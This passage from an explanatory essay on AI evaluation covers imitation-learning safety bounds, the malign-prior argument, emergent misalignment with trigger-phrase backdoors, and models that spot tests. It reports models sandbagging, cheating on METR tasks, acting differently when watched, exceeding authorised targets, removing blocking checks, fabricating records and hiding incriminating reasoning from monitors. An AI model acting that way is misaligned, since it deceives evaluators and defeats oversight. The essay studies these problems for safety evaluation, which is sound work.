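Because the total is finite, questions must eventually become rare, but the formula allows an enormous number of them first. The travel-agency simulation had 17 possible actions, 531,441 models and an α of 10^-14. If all the models started with equal weight, the bound was about 2 × 10^50, although the machine asked for help fewer than 500 times on average.

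The proven limit on the probability of bad events is just as loose. With the same figures, over the simulation's 32,768 steps, it falls below 100 per cent only for events whose probability under the human agent has more than 10^19 zeros after the decimal point. The theorem gives a strong guarantee against acts Ana would never commit, but the simulation is more encouraging than the theorem about acts she would merely be unlikely to commit.

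Size affects the bounds through w. If the machine halves a model's starting weight for every bit of its length, a more complicated person has a smaller w. The bounds grow roughly as the fourth power of 1 ÷ w, so each additional bit needed to describe Ana multiplies them by about 16. Cohen and colleagues suggest that if the machine watched her for a while before acting, the true model's weight would usually rise, which would lower the bounds.

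They require the true model to be among the candidates, but also acknowledge that there will always be some mismatch between a computational model and the person. If every candidate lacks Ana's rule against dishonesty, they may all agree on the wrong action, and the machine won't ask. The limit on bad events also requires an action to have the same consequences whether Ana or the machine chose it. That may not hold for a government whose citizens know that copies are in charge.

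*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen's announcement of the result, presents it as a way to limit "mesa-optimizers", learned models that pursue their own goals. Cohen didn't claim that eliminating them in practice would be easy. Ordinary training produces one network, without a ranked list of alternative models to compare it with. Developers could train several networks and compare them, but networks that share a fault would agree even when the system should ask for help.

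### Short programs that fit for the wrong reasons

In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that even an ideal preference for short programs might select an impostor. His argument concerns the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, a theoretical method of prediction that starts with every program a computer could run and gives shorter ones more weight. Programs that predict the data badly then lose weight, and the rest determine the forecast.

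Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* sets out the argument. Some short programs simulate universes, because simple laws can produce complicated results. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few rules. Agents with preferences might evolve in such a universe. If they worked out that somebody was using the universal prior to make important decisions, they would have a reason to influence its forecasts. They could arrange for their universe to output correct predictions for years, and then a false one when it mattered.

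In Ana's case, a program of this kind would match her record because its inhabitants wanted it to. A preference for short programs would have helped to select a deceptive imitation of her. The example directly challenges Roko's view that a minimal model has no exotic behaviours, because a few lines of code can produce very strange ones.

Not everybody accepts the argument. In *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the writer says it never made sense to him. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes another sceptic's view, that the universal prior weighs evidence properly. On this view, if the prior takes seriously the possibility that it is inside a simulation whose owners will interfere, we should too, and the interference isn't really an attack. The sceptic later changed his mind somewhat.

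The argument is also remote from actual AI. Nobody can run every program, and simulating a universe until intelligent life evolves would take far more computing than any training run. Cohen and colleagues mention considering only programs whose running time is proportional to the length of their input, which would presumably exclude most simulated universes. But a fast program can still fit for the wrong reasons, as the rule about Ana's loans did without containing any agents.

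Cohen and Hutter (2025) are more optimistic. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* answers six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction, including Christiano's and the argument from deceptive alignment. Most of the six, as Cohen and Hutter describe them, involve a subroutine inside the imitator. If they are right, a system that developers trained only to imitate people comes from something more like the college than the forum. Their conclusion is still much weaker than Roko's criterion requires, because a machine can be a poor copy of Ana without endangering humanity.

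### How far training spreads

Experiments with language models show that training on one subject can change behaviour on others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on thousands of examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20 per cent of the resulting model's answers were misaligned. Some said, for instance, that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to those questions.

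In a control experiment, the users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The model trained on these conversations didn't become broadly misaligned. Both models had learned to write insecure code, so testing only their code would have missed this difference. Someone who read the training data would have had a reason to look for it.

Betley and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. These models gave misaligned answers when the trigger was present and behaved normally without it. The experiment provides a real example of the secret string. It also poses a problem for Roko's claim about minimality, because ordinary training produced the conditional behaviour that his argument was supposed to exclude. However, the trigger was in the training data, so even a learner that preferred short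 programs would have needed the rule to fit the data. Developers who control the data can try to leave such triggers out.

Roko's plan to train an imitator on a more capable AI's output may require more than control over the data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences to remove any reference to the trait and trained a "student" model on what remained. The student also became fonder of owls. Misalignment spread from teacher to student in the same way.

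The researchers did not see the effect when teacher and student came from different base models, the models that developers start from before further training. A developer who inspected the numbers would have found nothing about owls, but one who knew that both models came from the same base model would have had reason to suspect that the trait might carry over.

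## Evaluating AI systems that can tell a test from real use

Developers still have to test a system, however much they know about how they trained it, and systems are getting better at recognising tests. This reverses the roles in Turing's game, because the AI is now the detector and the evaluator's test has to pass for real use.

### What a system can do and what it tends to do

A system's capability is what it can do, and its propensity is what it tends to do. Ana may be able to carry a sofa down four flights of stairs and still refuse four times in ten when asked. Roko's criterion is about propensities, so a machine that could write far better than Ana would still pass for her if it wrote as badly as she does whenever asked.

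Capability tests are meant to find the best performance a system can reach with good instructions, suitable tools and enough time. One genuine success shows that the system can do a task, even if it could tell it was being tested, but one failure doesn't show that it can't. Propensity tests estimate how often a system does something, so their results are useful only if the test conditions resemble the conditions the estimate is meant to cover.

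Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, point out that a system that recognises a test can bias either kind of estimate, in either direction:

| What the test estimates | Why the estimate may be too low | Why the estimate may be too high |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The system deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging | The system uses its knowledge that the task is a test to cheat |
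| Propensity to misbehave | The system behaves well because it thinks someone is checking | The system misbehaves because it thinks a simulation has no consequences |

Evaluators worry most about estimates that are too low, because they make a dangerous system look safe. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Karnofsky describes the "Lance Armstrong problem", named after the cyclist who seemed unusually clean while running a sophisticated doping operation. If developers change how they train a model and then catch it deceiving people less often, the model may have become more honest, better at deceiving them, or better at judging when they would catch it. They can't tell which from the falling count alone, though Karnofsky thinks the last change could still be useful if developers audited enough real use.

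Karnofsky's "King Lear problem" is that an AI may behave differently once people lose power over it. Two of Lear's daughters flattered him while he was dividing up his kingdom and turned on him once they had it. An evaluator can observe how an AI behaves while people can switch it off, but can't safely remove that ability to see whether the behavior changes.

The size of the bias depends on how often the system recognises a test and how much this changes its behaviour. Suppose a system takes a forbidden shortcut in 2 per cent of the conversations it classifies as tests and in 10 per cent of all others. If it recognises 80 per cent of an evaluator's tests, the evaluator will observe a rate of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10, or 3.6 per cent. If it misclassifies 5 per cent of real conversations as tests, the rate in real use is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 10, or 9.6 per cent. An evaluator who knew the two shortcut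 rates and how often the system classifies real conversations as tests could calculate the rate in real use.

### How often models recognise a test

Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of this ability in 2025. According to Li and colleagues, Needham's team showed nine leading models transcripts from a collection of 1,000, drawn from 61 sources, and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The usual score for this task is the AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The highest scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents, models that carry out tasks with tools.

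Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 746 newer transcripts and 12 models. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than the company's older ones. An AUROC of A implies a total variation distance of at least

1 − √(2(1 − A))

between the model's ratings of tests and its ratings of real conversations. For Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.89, this is about 0.53. Somebody who saw only its ratings could therefore tell these tests from these real conversations at least 77 per cent of the time, if both were equally common.

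The scores depend on choices that have little to do with the model being tested. Every model that Li and colleagues checked for this rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, so a score depends on which model's conversations the researchers collect. Questions chosen to suit one model can lower another's score by up to 0.08. Li and colleagues warn that such effects can be larger than the differences between models.

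They also measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked. Other researchers count how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it may be in a test in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in up to a third of some tests. Anthropic reported that the rate rose from 20 to 80 per cent during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported a rise from 2 to 20.6 per cent during one experimental training run in September 2025.

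Counts of how often models mention being tested probably miss many cases in which they detect a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models and found that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the models' internal activity. Yet in more than 93.9 per cent of samples, the models wrote nothing to suggest that they had detected a test. They may still have used the difference without mentioning it, though the classifier's success doesn't prove that they did.

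Recent system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with their models, try to separate noticing a test from acting on it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses "verbalized metagaming" for reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. It reserves "oversight gaming" for cases where the model acts on this reasoning in a way that makes the result less meaningful.

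Anthropic attempted something similar with the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026. According to the system card, quoted in cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a judging model linked internal signs of evaluation awareness to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

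cheema complains that the card gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect. A model that behaved slightly more politely in 43 per cent of tests would be much less worrying than one that hid a plan in 1 per cent. cheema would like to see "evaluation invariance", meaning that a model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is taking a test. Roko's criterion requires something close to this, since Ana's own behaviour sets the only difference it allows, but invariance alone is not enough. A machine can be consistently unlike Ana.

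### What recognising a test does to behaviour

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models respond to warnings or restrictions during a long task in a safety test and in real use. The real cases were similar situations taken from anonymised records of the coding tool Codex. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being in a test in 57 to 84 per cent of test runs, but in only 5 to 24 per cent of real cases.

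Success apparently depended on what a model took the purpose of the test to be. Models succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material. This makes sense, because a model that takes a warning for a planted instruction has a reason to ignore it.

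These two groups of runs may have differed in other ways, so Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling a model that it was in a test did not significantly change its success rate. Telling it the test's correct purpose or a wrong one changed the rate substantially, in opposite directions. The simple correction for the system that takes shortcuts would therefore fail here, because it distinguishes only between tests and real use and leaves out what the model thinks the test is for.

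The evidence covers only six models, and the match between tests and real cases is approximate. The test gave the wrong rates, but OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for ranking them.

A quick study of Anthropic's models found the effect that evaluators usually fear, in which a model behaves better when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put models in a test environment that offered a tempting shortcut, and in some runs added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of "agent behaviour". Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work very tentative.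 The result may be more consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's than it first appears, because the added line hinted at what the test was for.

Anthropic has also tried suppressing the model's internal signals of awareness that it is being tested. It reports, in a passage quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, that this modestly increased the model's cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions, with limited effects elsewhere. Ordinary tests may therefore make the model look safer than it is. But suspecting a test may also be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the experiment removed a defence that would have worked in real use.

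How much a model's behavior changes when it is told it might be monitored also depends on which value is at stake. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes a study in which Ray, Srivastava and colleagues gave ten models everyday dilemmas where obeying a rule meant setting aside a value such as sympathy. Across 32 values, the models followed the rule more often when told that someone might monitor them, by about 5 to 50 percentage points on average. The researchers call this "a property of the model-value pairing, not of the model alone", though they worded the rules differently for each value and couldn't fully separate the effect of the wording from that of the value. A single figure for a model is therefore an average over values and depends on how those values are weighted.

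Evaluators can learn little from a good score, as tests of GPT-6 Astra show. After OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases and Astra in none. Apollo Research also tested Astra and found low rates of misbehaviour. But Astra voiced much more awareness of being tested than Sol, and Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", according to the AI newsletter Transformer.

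Apollo's reasoning is the same as jimrandomh's about con artists who apply to a bank. It also means the low rates don't count against Astra.

### Three time horizons from the same runs

Cheating complicates capability tests too. The research organisation METR estimates a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. Its estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored those attempts:

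| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each method has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure makes the capability estimate depend on the model's propensity to cheat, because a model gets no credit for a task it cheated on but could have solved honestly. Counting it as success rewards skill at finding flaws in the test, which the tasks were not meant to measure. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval is nearly 900 times the lower end.

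The time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol has no definite value until a rule specifies how to count cheating. METR's standard rule removes that ambiguity, but METR still knows only that the value probably lies between 5 and 40 hours. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement, and adds that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how much a model cheats.

Such choices don't always change the score much. Anthropic found that three of Claude Opus 4.6's answers on BrowseComp, a test of web research, relied on unintended solutions that its own checks had missed. Marking them wrong lowered the score from 83.97 to 83.73 per cent.

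METR found the open cheating partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behavior. METR says it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. This is the Lance Armstrong problem again, and METR thinks resolving it requires deep access to a company's internal systems. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

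### Two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent. They came from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to its task. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

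The two headline scores also come from different reasoning efforts, a setting that controls how much the model thinks. A fairer comparison holds this constant:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Raising Astra's effort from low to maximum adds 45 points with the first harness and less than one with the second, so the benefit of extra effort depends on the harness.

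ARC Prize's two scores don't contradict each other, because they come from different systems. The systems share a model but have different memory settings, which are part of a system just as GPT-4.5's persona was in Jones and Bergen's Turing tests. METR, by contrast, scored one set of runs in three ways.

OpenAI had raised the issue about five weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Retaining reasoning and condensing histories raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI recommends the settings its products use, which makes sense for predicting what customers will get. For comparing models, it makes sense to use a minimal interface that treats every company's model alike, as ARC Prize wants.

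The comparison that spread after Astra's launch, 99.9 per cent against Sol's 7.8, was misleading because it mixed results from two harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, after TNW had made the same comparison in its own coverage. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now explains which harnesses its results use.

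Two products built on the same model can also respond differently. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says both products use the same underlying model with different safeguards. When Fable's safeguards block a request about cybersecurity or biology, another Claude model answers instead. A test of Mythos therefore doesn't show how Fable will respond to those requests.

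### What evaluators do about it

One response is to make tests more like real use. OpenAI tests new models by having them continue real conversations, the method that Williams and colleagues used for their forecasts. For agents, another model simulates the replies of their tools. OpenAI concedes that inconsistent replies can reveal the simulation, and that an environment realistic enough for one generation of models may not be realistic enough for the next. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages at the end of a conversation and still found traces of the model that wrote the original.

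OpenAI also builds tests from real incidents, and argues that a test should match the mix and length of tasks in real use. It reports that doing better on these tests led to safer behaviour after deployment. Tests need this kind of evidence, though the company is describing its own product.

A second response is to search harder for bad behaviour. OpenAI gives auditing agents a lot of computing power and lets them change the task, watch how the model reacts and try again. The agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records. Like other deliberate searches for failures, this method doesn't measure how often the failures occur in ordinary use.

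Monitoring after release examines real use, so it doesn't have to imitate it. OpenAI monitors Astra whenever it uses tools for customers. But monitors miss things, and when a safeguard blocks an action, no one learns what the model would have done next. OpenAI also found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol did and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. From jimrandomh's point of view, monitoring also comes late, because the model is already in use.

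Outside evaluators are now getting evidence about how companies make their models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes agreements OpenAI signed in November 2026 for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to work inside the company. Apollo will have a team of six there for four months. It will first assess the claim that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, which concerns how the models were made rather than how they perform on tests. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

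The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks signatories to draw out a model's capabilities and propensities with state-of-the-art methods, and to minimise the risk that the model deceives its evaluators, for example by sandbagging. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from deployment, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* recommends that policymakers keep models' reasoning readable, standardise access for outside evaluators and strengthen safeguards after release.

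### What a report has to state

In psychology, a test has construct validity if it measures the property it is meant to measure. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl developed the idea in 1955 for traits that nobody can observe directly. One way to check validity is to see whether scores change only with things that should affect them. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, success changed with the model's guess about the purpose of the test, which is evidence against the test's validity as a measure of respect for warnings. However, the test's ranking of the models agreed with their ranking in real use, which is evidence for its validity.

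A result can also describe a definite property that isn't the one people care about. Astra's 62.7 per cent is a fact about Astra on the Standard harness, whether or not the games measure general intelligence. To describe a definite property, a report has to state:

- the exact system, including the model version, instructions, tools, memory settings, reasoning effort and filters
- the conditions, including how the evaluators chose the tasks and what signs of a test they contained
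- what counts as success or misbehaviour, and how the evaluators scored cheating and refusals
- who or what judged the results, and how often that judge makes mistakes
- the target or threshold for comparison, and the tolerance
- whether the figure is an average, a worst case or the best of several attempts

Readers also need the number of runs and an interval to know how well the evaluators measured the property. They can apply the result outside the test only if they know how hard the evaluators tried to draw out a capability, or how much a propensity has differed between tests and real use. METR's figure of 11.3 hours comes with its scoring rule, its interval and a warning not to rely on it. The version of the Astra result that spread, "Astra scores 99.9 per cent", doesn't even identify the system.
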